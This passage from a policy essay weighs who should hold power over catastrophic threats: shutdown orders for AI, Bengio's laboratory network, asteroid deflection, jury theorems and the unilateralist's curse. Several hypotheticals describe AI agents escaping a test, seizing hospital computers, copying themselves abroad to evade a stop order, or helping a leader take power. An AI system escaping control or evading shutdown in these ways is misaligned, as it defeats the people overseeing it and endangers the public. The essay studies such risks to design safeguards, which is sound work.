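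The lack of a standard has already mattered. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, because Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls the order "standardless" and says it rested on disputed technical facts and personality conflicts. He notes that Amodei had himself argued that month that the government should have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

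### Spreading control inside the state

In *Locked Down* (2026), the policy analyst Anton Leicht expects governments to take control of advanced AI whether or not anyone writes good rules for it. States have repeatedly absorbed powerful technologies, from tanks to supercomputers, to protect their monopoly on violence. They failed with encryption because it was too hard to seize and hold. AI depends on large data centres, scarce chips and nervous investors, which gives governments more ways to control it. They could even use the best AI to watch for rival projects and so keep control for a long time.

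Developers answer questions about security with probabilities. They say thieves would need time to copy a model, or that users would probably find few ways around its safeguards. Leicht thinks no intelligence official or frightened politician will accept such answers for long. Government control can also grow without a new law, because an administration may ask to be involved and companies may agree because they fear something worse.

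If he is right, opposing all state control would leave its design to the people who want the most control. He would divide power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside bodies. Kapoor and Narayanan would dispute his premise because they doubt that governments can keep AI scarce. Both views could be correct for a time, because a government may be able to control the most capable models, which need enormous data centres, while older abilities spread to ordinary computers.

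Dividing power among officials does not deal with an AI system that gains influence of its own. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth "societal actor" beside people, the state and enterprises. Its reason is that such systems already affect who gets a loan or a job and what people read, often with little human involvement. It does not claim that AI is conscious or a legal person.

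One framework distinguishes five kinds of power: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative, authoritative and physical. An analyst can use the list to see which of the four actors is gaining too much of each. The list also helps to reveal power that a constitution overlooks. An AI system could, for example, shape the information on which a legislature votes without holding any office. The remedy is a federal arrangement with many centres of authority, in which the actors check one another. But this arrangement should not give an AI system a vote on its own shutdown, since a misaligned system could use the vote to protect itself.

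### Bengio's network of laboratories

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would divide control of the most powerful AI between countries. His *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) proposes a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies, funded mostly by governments but run independently of them. The laboratories would have one mission, to build safe AI that can defend humanity against "rogue" AI, and their rules would forbid using it for military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them, set safety standards and perhaps pool their computing power.

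The laboratories would share their progress with one another. If one of them created a rogue AI, or its country became a dictatorship, the others could oppose it with AI of similar ability. The laboratories would also have little reason to skimp on safety, like teams in the race model that do not mind who wins.

That benefit would not extend to companies and states outside the network, which could keep racing. The laboratories would also need enough money and computing power to keep up with them. Sharing methods could spread the same hidden flaw to every laboratory, causing their defenses to fail together. Bengio hopes that the laboratories will try different approaches, but this would help only if they kept some of those differences after sharing their results.

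Bengio also wants to hide the defensive methods from criminals and rogue AI, so the public could not inspect them and would have to trust the umbrella organisation. If that organisation controlled all the money and computers, it could become a single point of failure. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) still treats concentrated power as one of three catastrophic risks, along with destruction by weak actors and loss of control.

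### One complete shutdown procedure

The table combines and adapts these proposals into a single-country procedure for a shutdown order. Some details, such as the 48-hour limit, are invented to make the procedure complete.

| Step | Rule | Main model |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An AI system has escaped its operator's control in a recorded incident, and evidence suggests it could soon cause mass harm | Cato Institute |
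| Order | The director of a civilian safety agency, whom the legislature has appointed in advance for a fixed term, may order named systems off; the president may only ask for an order | Roman dictatorship, Leicht |
| Scope | The operator must stop and preserve the systems; no official may seize or use them | Cato Institute |
| First confirmation | A majority of five independent experts must confirm the trigger within 48 hours | Cato Institute |
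| Second confirmation | A majority of the legislature must approve within 14 days | Cato Institute |
| Expiry | Approval lasts two months; successive renewals need 60, 70 and then 80 per cent | Ackerman |
| Review | A court hears the company within seven days; an opposition-led committee sees all the evidence and reports within a year of the end | Ackerman |
| Penalty | Anyone who knowingly gives false evidence loses office and faces prosecution; after an honest mistake, the state compensates the company | Partly Ackerman |

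An emergency order could expire while the system it covered was still dangerous. The agency could therefore ask a court to ban that system for longer under ordinary law, and the company would have time to answer the evidence.

Suppose a company's agents escape from a test at two in the morning and begin taking over hospital computers. The engineers want to watch them for a day before ending the test. A hospital sends its records to the agency, and at four the director orders the company to stop the model. The company does so within the hour. The following evening, the experts confirm the trigger by four votes to one. On the sixth day, the court lets the company restart an older model that took no part in the attack.

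The legislature approves the order on the twelfth day by 64 votes to 36. Two months later only 57 members vote to renew it, three fewer than necessary, so it lapses. By then the agency has shown in court that the model would probably escape again, and the court has banned the model until it passes an independent test. The committee later finds that the agency's night staff ignored an earlier call from another hospital.

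The order works because the company still controls the machines the agents are running on. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, warn that current American proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. If the agents had copied themselves abroad, the director could have followed every rule and still failed to stop them.

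Suppose a president expects to lose an election seven weeks away. His opponents rely on one company's AI system to run their campaign, and he claims that secret intelligence shows the system is about to attack the power grid. He cannot give the emergency order himself, and an honest director refuses to give it because no incident has occurred.

A director loyal to the president might give the order anyway, and the opposition would lose the system immediately. The experts would ask for records of the incident, receive none and let the order lapse after 48 hours. If the president had also corrupted three of the experts, the company would have to persuade a judge to reject secret evidence. If the judge deferred to the president, the legislature would vote by the fourteenth day. The president's party might hold 55 of the 100 seats, and its members could keep the system off for another two months,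 until after the election.

The simple majority is therefore the weakest point. Requiring 60 per cent for any order that would last beyond an election could strengthen it. The 45 opposition members, who would have seen in committee that the government had no evidence of an incident, could then end this order after two weeks. Two weeks without the system could still decide a close election, but the president would not gain control of the system, as he would have with a power to seize it.

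### When the checks are too slow, or end too soon

Checks need not delay the first response to a disaster, though critics usually complain that they would. The Cato Institute replies that its limits would not stop a governor from acting in the first hours, and in the procedure above every confirmation comes after the order. Delay is more likely to come from a director who is asleep, frightened or corrupt. Letting any one of three officials in separate agencies give the first order would reduce this danger. It would also produce more false alarms, but each would last at most 48 hours if the experts did their job. If a disaster was over in minutes, only automatic safeguards or the operator's own staff could respond in time.

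The legal scholars Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet suggested a different answer to emergencies for which the law is unsuited. Officials would openly break the law, then face punishment unless the public approved. This avoids creating legal precedents for oppression. Ackerman objects that officials who treat lawbreaking as a virtue may keep doing it. AI strengthens his objection, because an official whose AI systems could protect him from arrest would have little reason to ask for approval.

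Requiring a larger majority for each renewal is risky when the emergency measure is a shutdown, because ending it may let a dangerous machine run again, whereas ending mass detention restores people's liberty. Once renewal requires 80 per cent of the vote, a company would need only 21 allies in a chamber of 100 to get its system back. A ban under ordinary law could keep the system off, but only if the legislature had given courts the power to impose one and the agency had gathered enough evidence in time.

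### When the definition of emergency stretches

Ackerman has little faith in legal definitions of an emergency on their own. A president can always find clever lawyers to stretch them, and a frightened public will listen to the president. He expects repeated votes to do more, because the government must explain each time why the emergency should continue. Written limits then help wavering legislators vote against an extension.

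Creating emergency powers may still tempt officials to use them for ordinary trouble, as Ackerman acknowledges. In *The anti-emergency Constitution*, a reply to Ackerman's proposal, Laurence Tribe is wary of gaps in the constitution during which those in power may do whatever they think will save the nation. These concerns would be decisive if the alternative were a government without emergency powers over AI, but the June order against Anthropic shows that the American government can already use export law to shut down a model. A narrow shutdown law would be an improvement if it replaced such powers. If it only added another, a president could choose whichever had the weakest checks.

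Frequent emergencies would also weaken the limits on emergency powers. Ackerman says his plan suits occasional attacks, and that no legal structure would prevent a disaster for civil liberties if attacks became too common. AI incidents might happen every month, and a legislature would then have to handle most of them through inspections, licences and ordinary courts, and reserve the emergency procedure for the few that could not wait.

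### When the official controls the AI

The hardest case is an official who can ignore the vote. Rome's rules depended on people being willing and able to enforce them. In 82 BC, after winning a civil war, the general Lucius Cornelius Sulla bypassed the usual method of appointment and had a law passed making him dictator. Julius Caesar later became dictator for ten years and then for life. Both kept the title of dictator but discarded the limits that had made the office safe.

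A leader with obedient AI soldiers and officials could do the same. An escalating majority requirement would not remove him if the machines guarding the legislature followed his orders. The shutdown procedure reduces this danger by authorizing the director to stop AI systems but not to command them. For the limit to hold in practice, the agency must also lack the passwords, computers and trained staff it would need to run them.

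Technical controls can make some rules harder to ignore. For example, no presidential order could override the signature chips that Buterin proposes. Such controls would have to be in place before any official was able to replace the chips or seize the keys. Bengio's laboratories might provide a check from abroad, since a usurper in one country would face AI of similar ability in others. That check could prevent him from ruling the world, but it might not free his own country, and using the foreign AI against him could mean war.

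## Which threats need one actor and which need everyone

Bengio's network of laboratories could stop a would-be conqueror if any one laboratory succeeded, but preventing the theft of a dangerous model would require every laboratory to keep thieves out. Adding a laboratory would therefore make a conqueror easier to stop but also increase the risk of theft.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out this difference for public goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they helped to pay. Economists had usually assumed that a group receives the sum of its members' contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) added two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the group receives only the smallest contribution. If each landowner on an island builds one stretch of the sea wall, the water comes in over the lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, the group receives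 the largest contribution, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one finds it.

Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applied these rules to problems that cross borders. According to Anomaly's (2009) review, also titled *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett arranges these problems along a spectrum. One country with the right missiles could divert an asteroid for everybody. Eradicating polio requires every country to take part. Slowing climate change depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, so it requires the large emitters but could succeed without a small country such as Monaco.

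### Who has a reason to help

Hirshleifer concluded that people shirk least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. A landowner who skimps on his stretch of wall floods his own fields, but a laboratory that gives up its research may still get the vaccine from another. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* by having participants contribute one after another, and the results strongly confirmed it. Hirshleifer thought the weakest-link rule also explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on each person doing his duty.

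That is encouraging only if every member wants the wall to hold and can afford to build it. Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) classes defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link problem, because a germ released in one country endangers all the others. Each country gets only a fraction of the benefit of its own precautions and cannot count on its neighbours to take theirs. Barrett therefore expects countries to spend less on preventing an attack and more on stockpiling vaccines for themselves.

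The eradication of smallpox came close to failing for similar reasons. By the estimates Barrett cites, about $98 million in international aid helped save the world $1.35 billion a year, yet rich countries gave little beyond their compulsory share. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977. Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, and Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* casts doubt on whether eradication would succeed today. Still, countries eradicated smallpox without a world government, so a threat that needs every country's help does not always require an authority that can command them all.

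Barrett is more hopeful than Hirshleifer about some best-shot problems. If the country that gains most from solving the problem would gain more than the solution costs, it has a reason to pay the whole cost itself. If the cost is greater than that country's benefit but less than the benefit to all countries together, they need to share the cost. Resources gives the example of an asteroid that will wipe out humanity in 25 years and concludes that a single country would pay to deflect it.

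The same reasoning is much weaker for a smaller asteroid heading for a region without a space programme, because the countries able to deflect it would gain little by doing so. *Enabling planetary defense* (Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin, 2026) reports that a UN-endorsed advisory group has complained that no nation seems willing to take responsibility for planetary defence.

### How the odds change with the number of actors

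If each of *n* actors succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance that all succeed is *p*ⁿ.

If ten states each have an independent 30 per cent chance of deflecting an asteroid, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. A single state would have to be more than three times as reliable to match that.

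Suppose ten laboratories each hold a copy of a dangerous model and each has a 95 per cent chance of keeping it secure. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, each laboratory would need a 99.5 per cent chance of keeping its copy secure. Leaving the model with only one of the laboratories would also give a 95 per cent chance, without any improvement in security.

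The vulnerable world hypothesis draws on the fact that tiny individual risks can add up to a serious one when enough people pose them. If each of a million people has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 63 per cent. With 100,000 people it is 9.5 per cent, and with 10,000 it is 1 per cent.

All these figures apply only to independent actors, but real actors share rockets, software and ideas. In the table, each actor's own chance stays the same, and only how much the actors depend on one another varies. In the "partly dependent" column, there is a 20 per cent chance that the asteroid is a loose pile of rubble that nobody's method can move, and a 4 per cent chance that a flaw in shared software exposes all ten laboratories. The million people belong to groups of ten, and each group acts together or not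 at all.

| Outcome | Independent | Partly dependent | Completely dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of ten states deflects the asteroid | 97% | 79% | 30% |
| All ten laboratories keep the model secure | 60% | 86% | 95% |
| At least one of a million people causes a catastrophe this year | 63% | 10% | 0.0001% |

When actors' efforts tend to succeed or fail together, it is less likely that at least one succeeds and more likely that all do. States planning to deflect an asteroid should therefore use different methods, since only one needs to work. Laboratories guarding copies of the same model gain less from variety, because a thief needs only one copy. They should all use the best protection available, even if they then share its flaws.

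The individual chances can also change. Thieves who can mount only one serious attack will look for the worst-protected laboratory, so the average level of security is a poor guide to the risk. One person's failed attack may make others more likely to try. The attempts in the asteroid calculation need not come from different owners. One rich state could launch ten spacecraft of different designs, though a single bad decision by its government could cancel them all.

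### The asteroid deflection dilemma

The astronomers Sagan and Ostro (1994) warned in *Dangers of asteroid deflection* that a way of pushing asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it. A defence against an external threat would then create a threat from people, possibly a larger one. This is a reason not to leave asteroid deflection to one capable actor, even though it looks like the clearest case for doing so.

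Their longer article, *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), gives the odds. An asteroid about 1.5 kilometres wide would probably kill more than a billion people, but an impact of that kind happens only about once in 500,000 years. Suppose a deflection system, always ready for launch, removed this risk completely. It would still do more harm than good if it created a yearly chance greater than one in 500,000 that someone would use it to cause an equally bad impact. Sagan thought the chance of misuse was almost certainly larger than the chance of needing the system, according to Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits?*

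An attacker would need an asteroid that already passed close to the Earth. Sagan and Ostro estimated that, of the hundred or so large ones then known, only about one a century would come close enough. One of the best candidates, 1991 OA, would do so in 2070, and nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons could make it hit. But there were probably about 2,000 such asteroids. Once astronomers had catalogued nearly all of them to protect people from impacts, an attacker could use the catalogue to find a suitable one and send it towards the Earth, perhaps within a few years.

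Sagan and Ostro supported the survey anyway. They wanted to postpone building the deflection system until astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit, which would probably leave decades to prepare. They accepted that long-period comets, which come from far beyond the planets, might give only a few months' warning. They also thought it wildly unrealistic to control the technology in either of the obvious ways, by giving it to many nations so that each could counter misuse by the others, or by restricting it to the United Nations.

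Later writers have mostly been less worried about deliberate misuse. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* points out that a defender can push an asteroid in almost any direction, whereas an attacker has to hit the Earth. The asteroid would take months to arrive, and others could see it coming and push it away again. It might also devastate the attacker's own country, and someone who did not mind that could make a biological weapon more cheaply. Kendal and colleagues agree that practical constraints have mostly discredited the fear. These are good replies, but other countries can push the asteroid away only if they have deflection systems too, so that reply depends on dispersed power.

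A more ordinary dispute about authority has already come up. In December 2024 astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4, which initially seemed to have a 1.3 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Later observations removed the concern. Kendal and colleagues explain that an asteroid's possible impact sites lie along a corridor that crosses only some countries, and early estimates for this one included a site in India. A deflection that was too weak could move the impact from one country to another. NASA showed in 2022 that it could change an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it, so one country can carry out a deflection alone. Every country in the corridor has good reason to want a say in that decision, but nobody has a clear mandate to make it.

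AI built for defence poses a harder version of Sagan and Ostro's dilemma. A state might build a dominant AI because it fears a rival's. The state would not have to wait for a suitable asteroid, and its AI could act much faster and more selectively and might leave no other country able to resist. Most of the reasons not to worry about asteroid weapons would not apply.

### Does it matter where the threat starts?

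Concentrated power has both benefits and drawbacks even when the threat is external, such as an asteroid, rather than one that starts at the centre. A central authority could choose which way to push the asteroid and prevent two missions from undoing each other's work. But several independent attempts are more likely to succeed than one, and a monopoly on deflection would leave nobody able to correct its misuse.

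A pandemic is an external threat to every country except the one where it begins. Different parts of the response need different arrangements. One honest report can be enough to raise the alarm. When SARS broke out, Chinese authorities kept it secret, and Barrett writes that it spread around the world within weeks. International rules required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report SARS. Any independent laboratory or newspaper free to publish the news might have given other countries time to prepare.

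Vaccine research also needs only one success. A private American charity funded the research behind both main polio vaccines, and countries around the world now use them. Containing an outbreak is closer to a weakest-link problem, because a strain that escapes from one country can reach all the others. A government may need strong powers to isolate infected people, but it can use the same powers to silence a doctor who discovers an outbreak.

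The theft of a model's weights, its trained parameters, doesn't fit the rule. It starts at the centre, inside a developer, yet concentration makes it less likely. In the example above, one laboratory would be safer than ten if its chance of protecting its copy were above 60 per cent. That advantage ends once a thief has the weights.

A rogue system inside a laboratory also starts at the centre, and the laboratory is usually best placed to stop it, as OpenAI was during the attack on Hugging Face. Outsiders can still help detect the problem, and a laboratory can let them monitor its machines without giving them control. If the laboratory's staff would detect an escape 70 per cent of the time, and three outside bodies would each independently detect it 40 per cent of the time, at least one of the four would detect it about 94 per cent of the time.

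Outsiders may also have to defend themselves until the laboratory acts. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese trade report, says that Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help during the attack, but their built-in safeguards blocked the requests, so the company used GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. If closed developers had been the only source of capable AI, restrictions meant to stop attackers would have left Hugging Face without that help.

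A leader who uses AI to seize power fits the rule best, because the person who controls the off switch is the threat. But dividing control gives more people the means to try. Suppose one person controls all the most capable AI, has a 2 per cent chance each year of attempting a coup, and would face no effective opposition. The yearly risk of a successful coup is then 2 per cent. If ten people control comparable systems and each is just as likely to attempt a coup, the yearly chance of at least one attempt rises to about 18 per cent.

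But with ten controllers, anyone who attempts a coup faces nine opponents. If each opponent independently has a 30 per cent chance of stopping the coup, it succeeds only 4 per cent of the time, and the yearly risk of a successful coup falls to about 0.8 per cent. Ten controllers are safer than one if each opponent has at least a 23 per cent chance of stopping a coup. If all nine opponents rely on the same AI and so succeed or fail together, an attempt succeeds 70 per cent of the time and the yearly risk is 13 per cent. Several controllers who share one flawed system could therefore be more dangerous than a single controller.

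Who should have power over a threat depends less on where it starts than on whether one success would be enough to stop it, whether one failure would be fatal, and whether the people in control want to stop it. The case for central authority is strongest when many people could each cause a disaster or leak a dangerous model. Independent actors are most valuable for detection, research and resistance to a coup, provided they do not all depend on the same tools.

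### How long a monopoly on a capability lasts

Concentrating power can keep a dangerous capability from a million people only while few have it. For AI, the lag between closed and open-weight models roughly indicates how long that lasts. The research organisation Epoch AI finds that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests. Its earlier estimate was three months, so the lag is not clearly shrinking.

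The lag between open and closed models varies by model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open models took to match earlier scores by closed ones. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The lag also depends on the skill. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, which matter more than a general score for many of the dangers discussed here.

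Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but its estimate is close to Epoch's. Mozilla also reports that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That is doubtful, because Mozilla itself observes that each new round of releases restores the gap.

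The true lag may be longer than these public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the gap was almost twice as large on the private tests. At that ratio, Epoch's average would rise to nearly eight months. According to the analysis, however, private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside providers, which may make the models perform worse.

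A monopoly can also last longer than the lag between releases if a developer uses a model internally for months before announcing it. People who can download a model can't always run it. @IT notes that Kimi K3 is too large to run realistically on a user's own computer. It also reports that Meta has moved from open to closed models and that developers are generally taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model. If other open developers followed Meta, the lag could grow. But a rival closed developer might match a capability well before any open model did.

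These figures suggest that open models gain a capability roughly three to eight months after its public release. That is long enough to warn governments and repair much of the most important software, but too short to negotiate a treaty or build a worldwide system of inspection. Anyone who relies on a single developer's lead to keep people safe therefore needs a plan for when the lead runs out. A few months might also be enough for a coup, if the leading developer's AI were capable of one, and a successful usurper could forbid everyone else to catch up.

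## Whether one person or a group decides better under threat

No matter who controls a dangerous system, someone has to judge whether an alarm about it is real, perhaps within minutes and from poor evidence. One person can decide faster than a committee and will not weaken the decision to please colleagues. But people in a group may catch each other's mistakes, which someone deciding alone cannot rely on. The mathematics of group decisions shows when this happens, and a few historical cases show how individuals have behaved when the stakes were extremely high.

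### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic argument for groups in 1785. His theorem applies to a group choosing by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. If every member has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the members' mistakes are independent, then the group's chance of being right rises towards certainty as it grows. When each member is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of five is right 68 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent. When each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time.

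Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, a secret ballot prevents voters from copying one another, but they may still have read the same witness reports, learned the same methods or sat in the same heat and noise. Whatever misleads one voter will probably mislead the others. A more realistic version of the theorem assumes only that the shared evidence helps people more often than it misleads them. Larger groups still do better in this version, but they never become infallible. If the evidence misleads people one time in five, even a million voters will be right only about 80 per cent of the time.

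When members differ in skill, a group can also decide worse than its best member. Suppose one expert is right 90 per cent of the time and four colleagues are each right 60 per cent of the time. A majority vote of the five is right about 79 per cent of the time, so the group would do better to let the expert decide, provided it knows who the expert is. The philosopher David Estlund, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rejects rule by a competent few because nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt. His objection is especially strong in an unprecedented emergency, where nobody has a record of handling similar cases.

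### Five officials and one stop order

Condorcet treated all mistakes alike. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) distinguished between accepting a bad project and rejecting a good one. They compared a hierarchy, where a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, with a polyarchy, where any one unit can approve it. With equally skilled judges, a hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones, so an organisation's structure affects which mistakes it makes.

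Suppose five officials watch an AI system. Each calls for a stop in 80 per cent of real dangers and 10 per cent of false ones. If the "project" is the order to stop, a polyarchy lets any one official give it, while a hierarchy requires all five to agree. The table also includes two committee rules. Its last two columns assume that the officials judge independently half the time and otherwise all follow one shared report, which is as reliable as a single official.

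| Who must call for a stop | Real dangers stopped, independent | False alarms, independent | Real dangers stopped, report shared half the time | False alarms, report shared half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One official alone | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 99.97% | 41% | 90.0% | 25.5% |
| Any two of five | 99.3% | 8.1% | 89.7% | 9.1% |
| Any three of five | 94.2% | 0.9% | 87.1% | 5.4% |
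| All five | 32.8% | 0.001% | 56.4% | 5.0% |

Five independent officials who decide by majority miss far fewer real dangers and raise far fewer false alarms than one official. They lose much of that advantage when they share a report, missing about 13 per cent of real dangers instead of 6 and raising about six times as many false alarms. This loss of accuracy would be easy to overlook, because officials who have read the same report may look more united, and so more convincing, than officials who have investigated separately. Giving one of the five a different source of information could improve the decision more than adding a sixth official who reads the same report.

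As with the three watchers described earlier, the best rule depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose only one alarm in a hundred is real and the officials judge independently. Requiring three votes is best if a missed danger does between about 4 and 141 times as much harm as a false alarm. Requiring two votes is best between about 141 and 5,100 times, and letting any one official stop the system is best above that. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, likewise choose the level of agreement a committee requires according to the circumstances, and they also count the cost of having more people examine a project.

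The any-one rule carries risks of its own, even though an existential catastrophe would be far worse than 5,100 ordinary false alarms. Only about one stop in 42 under that rule would respond to a real danger, compared with about one in two if three officials had to agree. After forty needless shutdowns, engineers might start ignoring the order or look for a way around it. An attacker would also need to deceive or bribe only one official to switch off a system that others relied on for defence.

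A single official can act faster than a committee. Suppose three of the five must confer before stopping a system. If more than about 15 per cent of dangerous systems escape for good during that delay, the committee stops fewer real dangers than one official who acts at once. A rule like the shutdown procedure described earlier, under which one official can order a stop and others must soon confirm it, would avoid most of this loss.

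### Why releasing a system needs a different rule

Now suppose that the same five people run five companies, and each has a copy of the same new model, which is dangerous. Each person recognises the danger 80 per cent of the time and otherwise releases the model. It stays off the market only if all five hold back, which happens 32.8 per cent of the time. In the other 67.2 per cent, at least one of them releases it, although each is a fairly good judge and none wants to do harm.

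Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, someone will take the action more often than is best, even if all of them care only about the common good. The person who acts is usually the one who most overestimates the benefit. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, begins with the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where every other bidder thought the item was worth less, so the winner may have paid too much.

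The proposed remedy is a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone in such cases. An EA Forum entry suggests that people can follow it by discussing the decision first, adopting a group procedure, or accepting a norm of deferring to the others. Its examples of the unilateralist's curse include leaks about weapons technology and the decision to introduce rabbits to Australia. If all five companies had to approve the release, they would release the dangerous model only 0.03 per cent of the time, but they would release a safe model only 59 per cent of the time.

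If everyone must approve the release of an AI system, any one person can stop it. A society that fears a missed danger more than a false alarm should make a system easy to stop and hard to release. It can also usually reverse a mistaken stop by restarting the system, whereas nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. But stopping a system can sometimes do lasting damage too. Switching off an AI system that runs a power grid could kill people, so officials might reasonably require more agreement before doing it.

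The same curse applies to decisions to stop a system. When any one of five officials can halt it, the most worried official decides, and will halt a safe system 41 per cent of the time. Conformity would then mean letting the others overrule that official. The any-one rule may still be right, since the harm from needless stops may be worth accepting. But good intentions do not prevent the bias, whether it is towards acting or towards stopping.

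*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the principle of conformity and notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record does not support it. People who publish an unwelcome discovery or expose a secret danger often act alone, and others later thank them for it. This is a good reason not to apply the principle to every decision, but it is a weaker reason for existential risks, because nobody would be left to record a unilateral mistake that killed everyone. The principle also suits releasing a dangerous model better than warning about one, since people can check a warning before they act on it.

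Concern about catastrophe may make the curse worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a winner-takes-all race in which a disaster would hurt both competitors equally, whoever caused it. The size of the disaster therefore doesn't affect either competitor's decision whether to lead or follow. But if a developer believes that its own AI is safer than its rival's, fearing a larger disaster gives it more reason to win the race. The most worried developers may then race the fastest, even if their own safety work is inadequate. Two rivals can each believe that their own AI is the safer one, though at least one of them must be wrong.

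A developer can also give a model to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) compares this with a public release, assuming that early access leaves attackers a generation behind. It runs the calculation 150 times for each new model, varying the uncertain assumptions, and early access for defenders gives the best result in 80 to 95 per cent of runs. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, it is best in 95 per cent of runs, with a median head start of 12 rounds of the game. A rival's public release could end the head start early, so the unilateralist's curse applies here too.

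### What happens when a leader dies

These calculations take people's error rates as given, so they cannot show how much difference a real leader makes. Comparing countries under good and bad leaders would not show it either, because a recession can bring down a leader as well as result from bad leadership. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. Economic conditions have little to do with when a leader has a heart attack or dies in a plane crash, so such deaths change the leader at an essentially random time.

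They collected data on 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of the 105 who died in office, they left out the 28 who were assassinated, since an economic crisis might have provoked the killers. They also removed cases without enough data and deaths too close together to separate, which left 57. For each, they compared economic growth in the five years before the death with growth in the five years after, omitting the year of the death.

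On average, economic growth hardly changed after these leaders died. But it rose or fell by more than it normally did in the same countries, which suggests the leaders had made a difference. Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average raised growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. When they repeated the test as if each death had happened five or six years earlier, they found no unusual change, as expected if the method works.

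The effect came from autocracies, where the estimate rose to 2.1 points a year. It was especially strong where the ruler faced no political parties or legislature. In Mozambique, for example, the economy shrank by an average of 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, who ran a one-party state, and grew by 2.4 per cent a year after he died in 1986. In democracies, the deaths had no detectable effect on growth.

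These results suggest that a country depends more heavily on the quality of one person under an autocrat, for good or ill. They do not show that autocrats are worse on average. A society that would probably survive an existential threat under ordinary government has little reason to gamble on an autocrat, because it might not survive a bad one. If ordinary government would almost certainly fail, the chance of an exceptionally good ruler might be worth the risk.

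This inference stretches the evidence, because growth over five years is very different from a decision made in an hour. Jones and Olken found no unusual changes in wars after leaders died, but wars were too rare in the sample to rule out an effect. The sample was also small, especially for democracies, so a modest effect there could have gone unnoticed. A leader's time in office did not predict whether growth would improve after the leader's death, so the study does not support the common belief that rulers generally get worse the longer they rule.

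### Stanislav Petrov

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet satellite system that watched for nuclear missiles. According to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, the system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and tension between the two countries was high. Petrov, who later became known as the man who saved the world, correctly judged that the alarm was false and told his superiors so.

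The nuclear weapons scholar Pavel Podvig disputes that title on his site Russian Nuclear Forces (2022). He accepts Petrov's account of the night but argues that the Soviet Union expected to retaliate after nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory, not to launch its missiles on a warning alone. At least three levels of command stood between Petrov's centre and any decision to act, and Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised the mistake. At worst, he thinks, the leaders would have issued a preliminary command that made retaliation possible.

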